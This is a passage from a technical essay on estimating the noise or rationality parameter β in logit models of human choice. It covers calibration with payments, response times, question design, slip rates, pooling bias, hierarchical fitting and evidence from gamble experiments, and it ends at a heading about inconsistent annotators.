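The payments are known, so the coefficient on the payment difference is β, in units of 1/dollars. The costs still appear only multiplied by β, but the investigator can now divide by β to recover them.

Suppose a household is offered a payment to do its laundry at night instead of in the evening. It agrees 27% of the time when the payment is $1 and 73% of the time when it is $2. The log-odds of agreeing rise from −1 to +1 with the extra dollar, so β is 2 per dollar. The log-odds are zero at $1.50, so that is the payment that just makes up for the inconvenience of washing at night. Without a payment, the household would agree only 5% of the time, and we couldn't estimate both β and the inconvenience from that figure alone.

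Landolt and colleagues set β to 1 in their main analysis and outline in an appendix how to estimate it. The auctioneer first asks questions without payments, which gives every cost multiplied by β. It then offers a household the same schedule twice with different payments. The costs cancel, leaving

P(higher payment) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × payment difference)),

and the auctioneer estimates β from the answers and divides the earlier results by it. Any error in β passes into all the costs. If the estimate is 20% too high, every cost comes out 17% too low.

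The mathematics is sound, but offering identical schedules would probably fail with real people, and Landolt and colleagues did not test it on them. Someone offered $2 or $3 for following the same laundry schedule will take the $3 practically every time, just as people almost never pick a gamble that is worse in every respect. The estimated β would be enormous and would reflect people's ability to tell which payment is larger. Landolt and colleagues note that any two schedules would work in principle and that identical ones just simplify the analysis. Pairs with a real trade-off between money and inconvenience are better, because they produce the kind of error that β is supposed to describe.

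Using this yardstick to compare different people's β also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to each of them. If a dollar adds m to a person's reward, the coefficient on payment is βm. A rich person who hardly cares about $2 will therefore look less consistent than a poor person with the same β. Comparisons within one person avoid this problem as long as the payments are small enough for m to stay constant.

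### Several people, or one person several times

Suppose two people value everything alike but differ in consistency, with rationality parameters β₁ and β₂. If two options differ in reward by d, their log-odds of choosing the better one are β₁d and β₂d. The ratio of these log-odds is β₁/β₂, so we can estimate it from their choices without knowing the rewards. If one person picks the better option 88%, 73% and 62% of the time on three pairs, and the other 73%, 62% and 56%, the first person's β is twice the second's on every pair.

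These data still don't determine either β on its own. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that a person's consistency multiplies all of that person's fitted coefficients by the same factor, which analysts normally set to 1. *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized to Learn Humans' Navigational Escape Decisions in Emergencies* applies the same logic to two sets of choices, combining them to estimate the scale of one relative to the other. If the investigator measures β in dollars for one member of a group, the ratios give everyone else's β in dollars too.

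If two people share the same rewards, the ratio should be the same on every pair, so comparing it across pairs tests that assumption. When one person is more decisive about accuracy and the other about style, the ratio will change from pair to pair. A model that ignores this will give the person with unusual tastes a low β. Algorithms that learn from several annotators at once face the same risk.

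Asking one person the same question twice avoids confusing disagreement between people with noise. If the person chooses A with probability p each time, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) reports that people in experiments with gambles give the same answer 75% to 85% of the time on average. If all the pairs were equally hard, people would be picking the favoured gamble 85% to 92% of the time, and β times the reward gap would be between 1.8 and 2.4. The calculation doesn't require knowing which gamble is better, but it cannot separate a large β from a large gap.

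It also assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first. People who remember their earlier choice and stick to it will look more consistent than they are. In the line experiment, participants tended to choose the side they had chosen on the previous trial, so even answers about different pairs were not fully independent. A steady bias also makes people repeat their answers, which looks like consistency.

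### What response times add

All of these methods assume a shape for the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) begins by showing how much depends on that assumption. A person who picks x over y 70% of the time may still value y more on average. Suppose the value of x minus the value of y is +1 in 70% of trials and −4 in the other 30%. The difference then averages −0.5. Logit and probit exclude this case by assuming symmetrical noise, and no number of choices can test that assumption.

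Response times can help pin the noise down if people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger, which is well supported. In the example, the rare choices of y come from the large difference, so they should be quick. If they are slow, the example cannot be right.

To make this exact, let p be the probability of choosing x, and let Fx(t) and Fy(t) be the shares of x-choices and y-choices that the person completes by time t. The theorem states that x is worth at least as much as y if

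(1 − p) Fy(t) ≤ p Fx(t) for every t.

In words, the condition is that at any time t, at least as many trials have ended in x as in y. If v is the momentary difference, the average of v is the true gap. Larger differences produce faster answers, so the trials that have ended in x by time t are those with v above some threshold k, and the trials that have ended in y are those with v below −k. The condition therefore means that, for every k, v is above k at least as often as it is below −k, so its average cannot be negative.

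An investigator who assumes symmetrical noise can also use response times to tell which of two gaps is larger. Suppose a person picks z over x 80% of the time. By symmetry, the momentary difference v exceeds twice its average as often as it falls below zero, which is 20% of the time. These trials are the fastest quarter of the z-choices, so the cut-off time for that quarter is how long the person takes when v is exactly twice the true gap. In general, the right cut-off is the fastest (1 − p)/p of the z-choices, where p is the proportion of trials in which the person picks z. If the person picks z over y 60% of the time, for example, it is the fastest two thirds. If the cut-off time is longer for z against x than for z against y, z beats x by less than it beats y, so the person must prefer x to y, even if nobody offered them that pair. Average or median response times would not be reliable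 for this comparison.

Under the stronger assumption, shared by logit and probit, that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, the times also predict how often the person would choose x over y. The investigator does not need to know the distribution.

For estimating β, response times can help check the error model, but they don't set the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and the noise leaves both choices and response times unchanged if the rule linking reward differences to response speed is rescaled to match. Response times would fix the scale only if the investigator had already measured that rule on options of known value and could trust it to hold for the new ones.

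The line experiment supports the regularity, but it also shows that practice shortens response times. After adjusting for how hard the pair was, wrong choices took about 1.1 seconds longer than right ones, and each extra pixel of difference shortened the response by 0.13 seconds. But participants also became about 0.06 seconds faster with every trial. Over 120 trials that adds up to almost 8 seconds, more than the 5 seconds that separated the hardest pairs from the easiest. Anyone who compared response times for an early pair and a late one would mistake the effect of practice for a strong preference. With long written answers, reading time would also distort the comparison.

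### Which questions carry information about β

A good source for the scale does not help if the questions are too easy or too hard. Take a pair with a known reward gap d, which the person gets right with probability p. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β is d(1 − p) after a right answer and −dp after a wrong one. The average of its square is the Fisher information, which measures how much one answer is expected to contribute to the estimate:

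I(β) = d² p(1 − p).

After n such answers, the standard error of β is about 1/√(n I). Very hard pairs give little information about β because d is close to zero, so the person guesses at random regardless of their β. Very easy pairs also give little, since almost any reasonable β predicts a right answer and p(1 − p) is therefore close to zero. The following figures come from the formula, with the standard error set to a tenth of β.

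| Accuracy on the pair | Choices needed | Errors expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 10,000 | 4,500 |
| 60% | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 440 | 110 |
| 92% | 230 | 18 |
| 99% | 480 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 2,100 | 2 |

The best pairs are fairly easy ones. Using pairs with accuracy somewhat above 92% appears to lose little precision in the table, but the estimate then depends on so few errors that two or three slips would ruin it. Since nobody knows β before the experiment, it is sensible to include a range of gaps. For lines of around 240 pixels, Duffy and Smith used differences of 2 to 20 pixels in small steps, and accuracy ranged from 53% to 96%. In a companion experiment, reported in *An economist and a psychologist form a line* (Duffy and Smith, 2025), people chose among two to six lines and found the longest in 96% of easy trials, 75% of medium trials and 39% of difficult trials.

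When the reward is a weighted sum of several features, the questions must also vary enough to separate the weights. Landolt and colleagues choose them using D-optimal design, a standard method that favours pairs whose options differ widely and in different directions. For d features, it needs at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct pairs, which the planner can ask repeatedly, and the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of answers. But the method ignores how certain the answers will be, and when two options differ widely, the answer is often nearly certain. Such pairs weaken the guarantee, because the bound on the squared error contains the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) among the possible questions, where p is the probability that the person chooses a given option. That value is 4 if the person is equally likely to choose either option in every question, and about 100 if they answer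 some questions the same way 99% of the time.

### When noise and taste trade places

The problem gets worse if the investigator has to estimate the rewards and β from the same answers. Olschewski and colleagues study this for gambles, where the utility of a sum x is x to the power α, with α below 1 for cautious people and above 1 for those who like risk. In one pair from a set that researchers often use, gamble A pays 18 with a probability of 37% and otherwise 41, while gamble B pays 8 with a probability of 2% and otherwise 56. A cautious person with an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.12 and a risk-seeking person with an α of 1.2 and a β of 0.0188 would both choose B 74% of the time. In a second pair from the same set, they also favor the same gamble, each choosing it 63% of the time.

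In theory, two pairs are enough to determine two parameters, because unlimited data would reveal even the tiny remaining differences. Olschewski and colleagues call the failure to determine them in practice empirical underidentification. It arises because both people prefer the same gamble in each pair and differ only in how strongly they prefer it, which a change in β can offset.

To see how much the questions matter, they simulated a person answering 60 of them, estimated α and β from the answers by maximum likelihood, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of several settings. They set β so that about 80% of choices went to the gamble with the higher utility, and compared three sets of questions. The first used random gambles. The second, a kind common in published research, left out pairs in which one gamble is plainly worse or has a much higher average payment. The third was their own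 "switching" set, in which every pair has a value of α between 0.2 and 2.8 at which the preferred gamble changes.

| Set of questions | Average overestimate of β | Average size of error in β | Average size of error in α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | over 400% | 447% | 46% |
| Commonly used | over 100% | 168% | 21% |
| Switching | about 40% | 76% | 12% |

With the random questions, about 35% of the fits get wrong whether the person is cautious or risk-seeking. The estimates of β are too high on average because a run that happens to have few errors can push the estimate up almost without limit, while a run with many errors cannot push it below zero.

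One remedy is to rescale the utilities before applying the logit rule, so that changing α no longer changes the size of the gaps. Olschewski and colleagues tried four ways of doing this, including converting utilities back into money and dividing the gap by the spread of utilities in the pair. All four nearly removed the correlation between the estimates of α and β, which had been about −0.7. With the switching set, dividing by the spread reduced the average error in β from 76% to 24% and left the error in α at 12%. Other versions made α less accurate, and rescaling each utility by its position between the lowest and highest utilities in the whole set raised the error in α to 26%. That version also makes β depend on which gambles are in the set, so β values from different sets cannot be compared.

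Sixty different questions gave estimates at least as accurate as 15 questions asked four times each, contrary to the intuition that repeated questions are best for measuring consistency. The advantage was larger for β than for α. A random draw of only 15 questions may contain few informative ones, and asking them again does not help. Repetition is still useful for checking the model, since it shows inconsistency without assuming any particular utility function.

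Olschewski and colleagues recommend using questions on which people with different tastes would disagree, rescaling the utilities when β itself is of interest, and asking more questions than is customary. Published studies have fitted individual utility functions to as few as 10 or 20 choices. With 180 choices from the switching set and no rescaling, the average error is about 5% for α but still 40% for β. Rescaling reduces the error for β to 14%. Reaching 10% takes 300 choices, and 5% takes about 900. These figures are optimistic for real people because the simulated person followed exactly the model that was then fitted.

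## Fitting the parameter and checking the fit

Suppose a person in a calibration task makes 40 choices at each of three known reward differences, 1, 2 and 3, and picks the better option 25, 29 and 33 times, respectively. Their accuracy rises with the difference, as the logit rule predicts, so the next step is to find the β that makes these 120 choices most probable.

### A worked estimate

Let p(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)) be the chance of a right answer when the options differ by d. The likelihood of the whole record is

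p(1)²⁵ (1 − p(1))¹⁵ × p(2)²⁹ (1 − p(2))¹¹ × p(3)³³ (1 − p(3))⁷.

Its logarithm peaks at the same β and simplifies to

182β − 40 [ln(1 + exp(β)) + ln(1 + exp(2β)) + ln(1 + exp(3β))],

where 182 is the number of right answers weighted by the difference, 25 × 1 + 29 × 2 + 33 × 3. Setting the derivative to zero gives

40 [p(1) + 2p(2) + 3p(3)] = 182.

The left side is the weighted total that the model predicts. It always rises with β, and it is 171 at β = 0.4 and 190 at β = 0.6. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, which gives an estimate of about 0.505 per unit of reward.

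The Fisher information for each choice, d²p(d)(1 − p(d)), adds up over the 120 choices to

40 [0.235 + 0.783 + 1.329] ≈ 94,

and the standard error, 1/√94, is about 0.10. An approximate 95% interval for β runs from 0.30 to 0.71, which corresponds to an accuracy of between 65% and 80% at a difference of 2. More than half of the information comes from the 40 choices at the widest difference, and only a tenth from those at the narrowest.

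### Adding a slip rate

This fit attributes every mistake to logit noise. If people also slip, choosing at random with probability s, the chance of a right answer becomes (1 − s)p(d) + s/2. Slips can then account for some of the mistakes, so the best β rises. The table gives the best β for each of four fixed slip rates.

| Slip rate | Best β | Predicted accuracy at 1, 2 and 3 | Log-likelihood | Expected errors in 40 choices at a difference of 10 |
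|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 62%, 73%, 82% | −68.55 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 63%, 74%, 82% | −68.56 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 63%, 74%, 81% | −68.59 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 64%, 74%, 80% | −68.67 | 6.0 |

The best fit has no slips, but a slip rate of 30% fits almost as well. It lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.12, whereas the usual 95% criterion requires a drop of about 1.9 to rule out a slip rate. The 120 choices are therefore compatible with a β of 0.51 or 0.84. A few dozen very easy pairs would distinguish the two explanations much faster than more of the same questions. If the person made no errors in 40 choices at a difference of 10, a slip rate of 20% would be hard to believe, because it would produce that result only about 1% of the time.

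Estimating a separate slip rate for each person can make predictions worse, even when people do slip. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox simulated people who chose between gambles by a logit rule but answered at random 6.5% of the time. Wilcox fitted models to 100 choices per person and used them to predict choices between gambles with other prizes. The predictions were better when the fitted model wrongly left out slips, because the extra parameter made all the other estimates less stable. Real choices gave the same result, although models with random preferences usually predicted better with a slip rate. In a larger data set, Wilcox found that a person's estimated slip rate for one set of prizes did not correlate with their rate for another. Estimating one slip rate for the whole group is a sensible compromise.

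### A record without errors

If the person gets all 120 choices right, the log-likelihood is

−40 [ln(1 + exp(−β)) + ln(1 + exp(−2β)) + ln(1 + exp(−3β))],

which keeps rising towards zero as β grows. No finite value is best, and a fitting program will stop at some huge number that depends on its settings. Yet a perfect record does not require a perfect chooser. Someone with a β of 3 has a 13% chance of producing one on these questions. The record does give a lower limit, since anyone with a β below 2.6 would produce it less than 5% of the time.

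Estimates of β can also grow without bound when people do make mistakes. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) fits β to four successive blocks of an experiment with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The fitted model assumes that each player responds noisily to the other's noisy play. The estimates were 1.8, 1.6, 3.3 and then more than a million. A second method, which takes the observed frequencies of play as given, gave an estimate of zero for the last block. That block had only four rounds, and its choice frequencies did not fit the pattern the model predicts for any moderate β.

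The estimate stays finite with a prior, a probability distribution for how plausible each value of β is before the investigator sees the choices. If the prior for ln β is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, β has a 95% prior probability of lying between 0.14 and 7.1. For the perfect record, the product of this prior and the likelihood, taken as a function of ln β, peaks at a β of about 4.8. With a standard deviation of 2 it peaks at 6.3, so the exact estimate depends on the prior as much as on the choices. For the first person, who made 33 errors, the narrower prior moves the estimate only from 0.51 to 0.52.

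Guessing how often people will choose the better option is easier than guessing β directly. *Hierarchical models*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets a prior this way for an experiment in which 174 people each made 78 choices about dividing money with someone else. Its prior for a typical person's β implies that, at a payoff difference of 170, they choose the better option 63% of the time, with a 95% range from 52% to 98%. The fitted β was almost ten times the centre of the prior and implies that they do so more than 99% of the time. The data, more than 13,000 choices, easily outweighed this overly pessimistic prior, but a dozen choices from one person would not have.

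### When tastes are also unknown

So far this section has assumed that the rewards are known. When an investigator has to estimate both the rewards and β from the same choices, an error in either one produces an error in the other.

Suppose an annotator's reward for an answer is its accuracy plus w times its brevity, with a true β of 2 and a true w of 0.5. In 40 pairs, the answers are equally long and one is a unit more accurate, so the log-odds of choosing it are 2 and we expect about 35 such choices. In another 40 pairs, one answer is a unit more accurate but also a unit less brief, so the log-odds of choosing it are β(1 − w) = 1. If the annotator happens to pick the more accurate answer 37 times in the first set, the estimate of β rises to ln(37/3), or about 2.5. If the second set comes out exactly as expected, the estimate of 1 − w is then 1/2.5, so w is estimated at 0.6 instead of 0.5,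 even though the chance variation was only in pairs of equal length.

Not knowing w also makes the estimate of β less precise. If the investigator knew w, both sets would help to estimate β, and its standard error would be 0.40. If w is unknown, it can be adjusted to fit any result in the second set, so only the first set helps to estimate β, and the standard error is 0.49.

Estimates of β and of people's tastes depend on each other much more strongly in standard models of choice between gambles. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, fitted two such models to choices by 64 people. In both, the exponent that converts money into utility trades off against β, as it did in the simulations by Olschewski and colleagues. The correlation between the group's average β and average exponent was −0.92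 in one model and −0.82 in the other. Estimates of tastes can also be wrong on average. Turocy estimated risk aversion together with β in 30 simulated data sets, using two methods, and both gave an average risk aversion of about 0.55 when the true value was 0.44.

Asking better questions is the real solution, as the previous section explained. If that isn't possible, an investigator can fix one of the two parameters and check whether the conclusions depend on the value chosen. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* did this in a learning experiment that could not separate the temperature from the learning rate. It fixed the learning rate at 0.06 and then repeated the analysis with six values between 0.01 and 0.20. This protects comparisons of β between conditions from a poor choice of learning rate, but β itself still depends on the rate assumed.

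### Pooling people who differ

With few choices from each person, it is tempting to pool everyone and fit a single β. Suppose two people have β values of 0.5 and 3 and answer equally many questions. Their average β is 1.75, but their pooled choices rarely look like it. If p̄ is their average accuracy at a difference of d, the single β that reproduces it is

β(pooled) = (1/d) ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄)).

| Difference | Accuracy with β = 0.5 | Accuracy with β = 3 | Pooled accuracy | Apparent β |
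|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 1.74 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 95.3% | 78.8% | 1.31 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 99.8% | 86.4% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 99.99% | 90.9% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 100% | 99.7% | 0.57 |

Fitting one β to equal numbers of choices at differences of 1, 2 and 3 gives about 0.90, roughly half the true average. A sixfold gap between two people is plausible. If the spread estimated in the money-division experiment is right, about one in eight pairs of its participants differ by at least that much.

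Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved that this bias is general. Whenever people differ in β and choose between two options of unequal value, the pooled β is lower than their average. It approaches the average as the difference in reward shrinks and, under the logit rule, approaches the lowest β in the group as the difference grows. This happens because accuracy rises with β but with diminishing returns. At a difference of 2, the careful person hardly ever errs, so raising their β would change almost nothing. The other person makes 99% of the mistakes, so the pooled record mostly reflects how noisy that person is.

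A pooled β therefore may not carry over to other stakes, even if nobody's own β changes. Golman illustrates this with a game in which one action always pays one unit more than the other and people choose it 90% of the time. A single β of ln 9, or 2.2, fits that figure, but so does a population in which half the people have a β of 1.39 and half have a β of 461. If that population played for a hundredth of the payoff, the pooled β would rise from 2.2 to 108. Golman did not prove that the pooled β is below the population's average β when there are more than two options, but it was lower in 93% of about 8,000 simulated games, and its mean across the games was 85% of the population's average.

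Variation between people can also be mistaken for slips. A single person with a β of 1.55 who answers at random 16% of the time would match the pooled accuracy in the table to within two percentage points at differences of 1, 2 and 3. The two explanations can be distinguished only at a much larger difference, because the slips would continue while the noisier person's errors would nearly vanish.

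Pooling also distorts estimates of people's tastes. *Risk Preferences, Gender Effects and Bayesian Econometrics* (Alam, Georgalos and Rolls, 2022) describes a group of 50 men who are neutral towards risk, 25 women who seek it and 25 who avoid it. A pooled model finds no risk aversion and no difference between men and women, even though none of the women is neutral towards risk.

### Hierarchical estimation

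Hierarchical estimation is a compromise between pooling everyone and fitting each person separately. Each person has their own β, but the model assumes that these values come from a common distribution. A usual choice is a normal distribution for ln β, with centre m and spread σ, since β cannot be negative. The fit estimates m and σ along with each person's β, so in effect everyone else's choices supply the prior for each person.

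The result is roughly a weighted average:

estimate of ln β = k × (the person's own estimate) + (1 − k) × m, with k = σ²/(σ² + e²),

where e is the standard error of the person's own estimate of ln β. This pull towards the centre is called shrinkage, and it is strongest for people whose own data are weak. Suppose the group has a central β of 1 and a σ of 0.8. For the person in the worked example, e is about 0.20 and k is 0.94, so the estimate moves only from 0.51 to 0.53. If the same estimate had come from 12 choices, e would be about 0.65 and k about 0.61, and β would move to 0.66.

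Investigators can estimate m and σ in two ways. One method averages the likelihood of a person's choices over many values of β drawn from the group's distribution, then finds the m and σ that make everyone's choices most probable. The Bayesian method also puts priors on m and σ and estimates them together with every individual's β. Alam and colleagues compared both methods with pooling. All three detected differences between men and women when the model of risk-taking was simple, but pooling missed differences that the other two found when the models were more complex.

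Shrinkage makes estimates worse for people who really are unusual. Scheibehenne and Pachur had data from two sessions a week apart, with 138 choices per person in each. In one of their models, the correlation between people's β in the first session and in the second was 0.74 when they fitted each person separately but 0.29 when they fitted the group hierarchically. Several people had a high β both times, so their consistency was probably a stable trait, but the hierarchical fit pulled their estimates toward everyone else's. Scheibehenne and Pachur attribute much of this to β being entangled with the utility exponent, which leaves each person's β poorly determined and makes the hierarchical estimates depend heavily on the group.

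Hierarchical fitting helps more when each person makes fewer choices. When Scheibehenne and Pachur kept only a tenth of each person's choices from the first session, the hierarchical fit predicted the second session about 4% better than separate fits did. This is closer to the situation of annotators who each label only a few pairs. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* also reports that, in learning experiments, estimates with a prior taken from the group were far more reliable than plain maximum likelihood estimates. For people who answer many questions, the separate estimate is worth reporting as well, since a large gap between the two estimates shows whom shrinkage affects most.

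### Checking the fit

Before trusting an estimate, an investigator should check whether the method can recover a known β by picking a value, simulating answers to the actual questions, fitting those answers, and repeating this many times. Wilson and Collins (2019) introduce such modelling, with example code, in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. For the 120 questions above, estimates for a simulated person with a β of 0.5 would scatter by about 0.10 around the true value. With a β of 3, about 13% of the simulations would contain no errors and give an infinite estimate, so this design suits only fairly noisy people. A very low β causes a different problem when there are other parameters to estimate. In a simulation of learning, *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports good recovery except when choices were nearly random.

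Researchers often summarise recovery by the correlation between true and estimated values. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports high correlations for every parameter in a simulation of 200 people making 200 choices each. High correlations suggest that the estimates rank people in roughly the right order, but a method that doubled every β would also give a perfect correlation, so the errors themselves are more informative. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays with a true β of 1.5. The average estimate was almost exactly 1.5, but single estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2.

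Parameter recovery shows only that the method works when people follow the model. To test the model, the investigator can plot predicted against observed accuracy for each size of difference. In the worked example, the logit rule predicts 62.4%, 73.3% and 82.0%, and the person achieved 62.5%, 72.5% and 82.5%. Accuracy that levels off below 100% suggests slips. In pooled data, accuracy that is too high at small differences and too low at large ones may instead mean that people differ in β. With 40 choices per point, each observed rate has a standard error of about 6 to 8 percentage points. The plot will therefore reveal only large departures from the model, and the close match in this example does not rule out a slip rate of 30%.

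The next test is to predict choices that were not used in the fit. Some ways of scoring these predictions reward overconfidence. Suppose a person picks the better option 70% of the time. A model that predicts 70% gives an average probability of 0.58 to the choices the person makes, while a model that predicts 99% gives them about 0.70, so the average probability favors the wrong model. The log-likelihood avoids this problem, averaging −0.61 per choice for the first model and −1.39 for the second. Scheibehenne and Pachur found the same pattern in their data. As they raised β, the average probability kept improving, while the log-likelihood peaked at β = 0.14 and then got much worse.

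They also tried to predict each person's choices from the group's parameters. They scored these predictions by deviance, which is −2 times the log-likelihood, so lower is better and random guessing scores 191. In one model, the average of the separately fitted parameters scored 209, worse than guessing, while the hierarchical estimate of the group's centre scored 151. A few very high values of β had raised the average and made its predictions far too confident. The comparison slightly favoured the hierarchical fit because it had included earlier choices by the person whose later choices it predicted, but one person in 64 can hardly explain so large a gap.

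The hardest test is to predict choices in a new context, such as gambles with different prizes. Wilcox studied this using the same experiment and new set of prizes as in the comparison of error models described earlier. He excluded 12 of the 80 participants because they had chosen the safer gamble in at least 98 of the 100 choices used for fitting, which left too little variation to fit.

The aim was to explain why some people chose the safer gamble more often than others in the new context. To see how much success to expect, Wilcox simulated people whose tastes and β never changed, then fitted the model that had generated their choices to those choices.

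| Basis of the prediction | Variation between people explained, simulated | Variation between people explained, real |
|---|---|---|
| True choice probabilities | 67% | Unknown |
| Model fitted to 100 choices per person | 7% | 3% |
| Share of safe choices in the first context | 23% | 21% |

Estimation error alone thus removed about nine tenths of the explanatory power of a correct model with 100 choices per person, and counting safe choices worked better. Individual predictions also had large errors: among simulated choices where the true probability of playing safe was about 27%, a quarter of the predictions were 50% or more, and a tenth exceeded 75%.

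A failed prediction in a new context is therefore weak evidence that a person's β or tastes have changed. An investigator can repeat the fitting and prediction on simulated people whose parameters stay fixed, and check whether the predictions for real people are worse. Wilcox fitted each person separately, so a hierarchical model might lose less accuracy. The task was also harder than estimating β from known rewards, because Wilcox also had to estimate the utilities of two prizes and a slip rate. With rewards set by the investigator, 120 choices were enough to estimate a β of 0.51 to within about 20%.

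## How much noise differs from person to person

Most methods for learning rewards give everyone the same β, so it matters how much β varies between real people. The best evidence comes from experiments in which economists asked people to choose between gambles.

In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) gave subjects 100 such choices and repeated all of them on a second occasion. They compared several theories of how people value gambles and found that, for many subjects, the more elaborate theories were not clearly better than expected utility. Noise estimates from this kind of analysis are hard to compare between people because Hey and Orme added noise to utility, whose unit changes with risk aversion, as in the $40 example.

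### Slips in the Dutch population

Von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström (2008), in *Risk Preferences in the Small for a Large Population*, avoided this problem by measuring noise in euros. Their internet experiment collected 73,084 choices from 1,422 members of a representative Dutch panel, about 51 each. On one screen, option A paid €27 or €33 and option B paid nothing or €69. The chance of the higher prize rose from 25% in the first row to 100% in the last. The last row therefore offered a certain €33 or a certain €69, so choosing the €33 was a mistake whatever the person's attitude to risk.

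For each option, the researchers calculated the sure amount the person would find equally good. They applied the logit rule to the difference between these amounts and added a slip rate. In their hierarchical model, each person had their own tastes and slip rate, but everyone shared a single β. They estimated β at about 0.25 per euro, so someone who never slips takes an option worth €10 more 92% of the time. The table shows how different slip rates change this figure.

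| Participant | Slip rate | Accuracy when one option is worth €10 more | Accuracy at very large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median student in a parallel laboratory experiment | 0.5% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Median member of the Dutch panel | 8% | 89% | 96% |
| Panel member noisier than about four in five others | 34% | 78% | 83% |
| Median person over 65 with little education, income and wealth | 40% | 75% | 80% |

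The fitted distribution implies that about one panel member in ten slips on less than 1% of choices, while another one in ten slips on more than half. One woman chose consistently enough to put her slip rate below 7% with 95% probability, while another's choices were so erratic that they revealed practically nothing about her tastes. Most people fell between these extremes, and von Gaudecker and colleagues saw no natural cutoff for excluding people as too noisy.

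Age and education had the clearest relation to slips. For young men with little education, income and wealth, the median slip rate was 10%. It was 40% for otherwise similar men over 65, and 4% for young men with a university education. People who rushed through the experiment in under nine minutes also slipped more. The 178 students in the laboratory were much more alike than the panel from the general public, with 88% of the students having a slip rate below 10%, compared with just over half of the panel.

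But these characteristics don't predict any one person's noise well. Adding age, sex, education, income, wealth, financial knowledge and completion time to the model reduced the unexplained variance in slip rates, measured on the log-odds scale, by only about 14%. An investigator could safely predict that a group of pensioners with little schooling would be noisier than a group of students, but not how noisy a particular pensioner would be.

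Everyone in the model has the same β, so any real difference in β shows up as a difference in slips. Von Gaudecker and colleagues thought the two kinds of difference would be hard to estimate separately in practice. They also excluded 138 people who finished implausibly fast, so noise probably varies even more in the full population.

### How noise can look like caution

Several studies had reported that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. In *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (2018, published in 2020), Andersson, Holm and colleagues argued that noise can produce this result even if ability is unrelated to risk preference. They studied 1,396 Danish adults who had taken a test of 20 visual puzzles and completed two lists of ten choices about a year apart.

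In every row of the first list, the safer gamble pays 30 or 50 Danish crowns with equal probability, for an average of 40. The riskier gamble pays either 5 or a prize that rises from 60 in the first row to 220 in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payment takes the safer gamble in the first two rows and the riskier one in the rest.

Now suppose that another person has the same taste but a slip rate of s. If a person without slips would make k safe choices, the other person makes k(1 − s) of them deliberately. Slips add another 5s on average, because half of all random answers are safe. The expected number of safe choices is therefore

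k(1 − s) + 5s = k + (5 − k)s.

Slips pull the number of safe choices towards five. Someone who would make 2 safe choices without slips (k = 2) makes 3.2 on average with a slip rate of 40%, and so looks more cautious than they are. If people with low test scores slip more often, a researcher who counts safe choices will conclude that low ability goes with risk aversion.

The second list has different prizes, so the same person should switch later, after five safe choices. Slips then don't change the average number of safe choices. For someone who would make more than five safe choices, slips lower that number and make the person look less risk-averse than they are. The next table shows the formula's results for both lists, assuming constant relative risk aversion.

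| Risk aversion (ρ) | Safe choices without slips: first list, second list, total | Safe choices with a 40% slip rate: first list, second list, total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 5, 7 | 3.2, 5, 8.2 |
| 0.25 | 3, 7, 10 | 3.8, 6.2, 10 |
| 0.5 | 5, 8, 13 | 5, 6.8, 11.8 |

Combining the lists removes the bias for a person with a risk aversion of 0.25, the average that Andersson and colleagues estimated. For this person, slips add 0.8 safe choices in the first list and remove 0.8 in the second. The bias remains for people who are more or less risk averse, and investigators cannot balance the questions perfectly because they do not know people's risk aversion in advance.

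The Danish data fit this explanation. When Andersson and colleagues assumed the same noise for everyone, each additional puzzle solved was associated with risk aversion about 0.015 lower in the first list, but there was no clear relation in the second. With both lists combined, the difference was 0.009 per puzzle. They then used a random-preference model in which both the spread of a person's tastes and the slip rate could depend on ability, age, sex, education and personality. The difference fell to 0.0065 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

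Ability was instead related to noise. Converted to slip rates, the estimates by Andersson and colleagues imply that a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the test has a slip rate about 6 percentage points lower. The rate is about 15 points higher for a person 30 years older, and 14 points lower for a person with at least four years of higher education than for one with basic schooling. Andersson and colleagues note that Choi, Kariv and colleagues also found younger and better-educated people to be more consistent in a 2014 study of consumer choice.

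The loss of statistical significance is weak evidence that ability is unrelated to risk aversion. The combined estimate shrank by only a quarter when noise was allowed to vary, and its 95% interval still includes an effect as large as the one in the first list. Chapman, Snowberg, Wang and Camerer chose their survey questions to limit the effect of noise, and they did find a relation between ability and risk preferences. The contrast between the two Danish lists is stronger evidence against a relation, because a real difference in taste should have appeared in both.

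The Danish slip rates also look too high. They average 51% over the two lists, compared with a median of 8% in the Dutch panel. This is probably because the Danish model gives people with the same measured characteristics the same typical risk aversion, so a person who consistently plays safe looks partly random. The Dutch model lets tastes differ freely between people, which makes it a better guide to the size of the spread.

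### Annotators who contradict themselves

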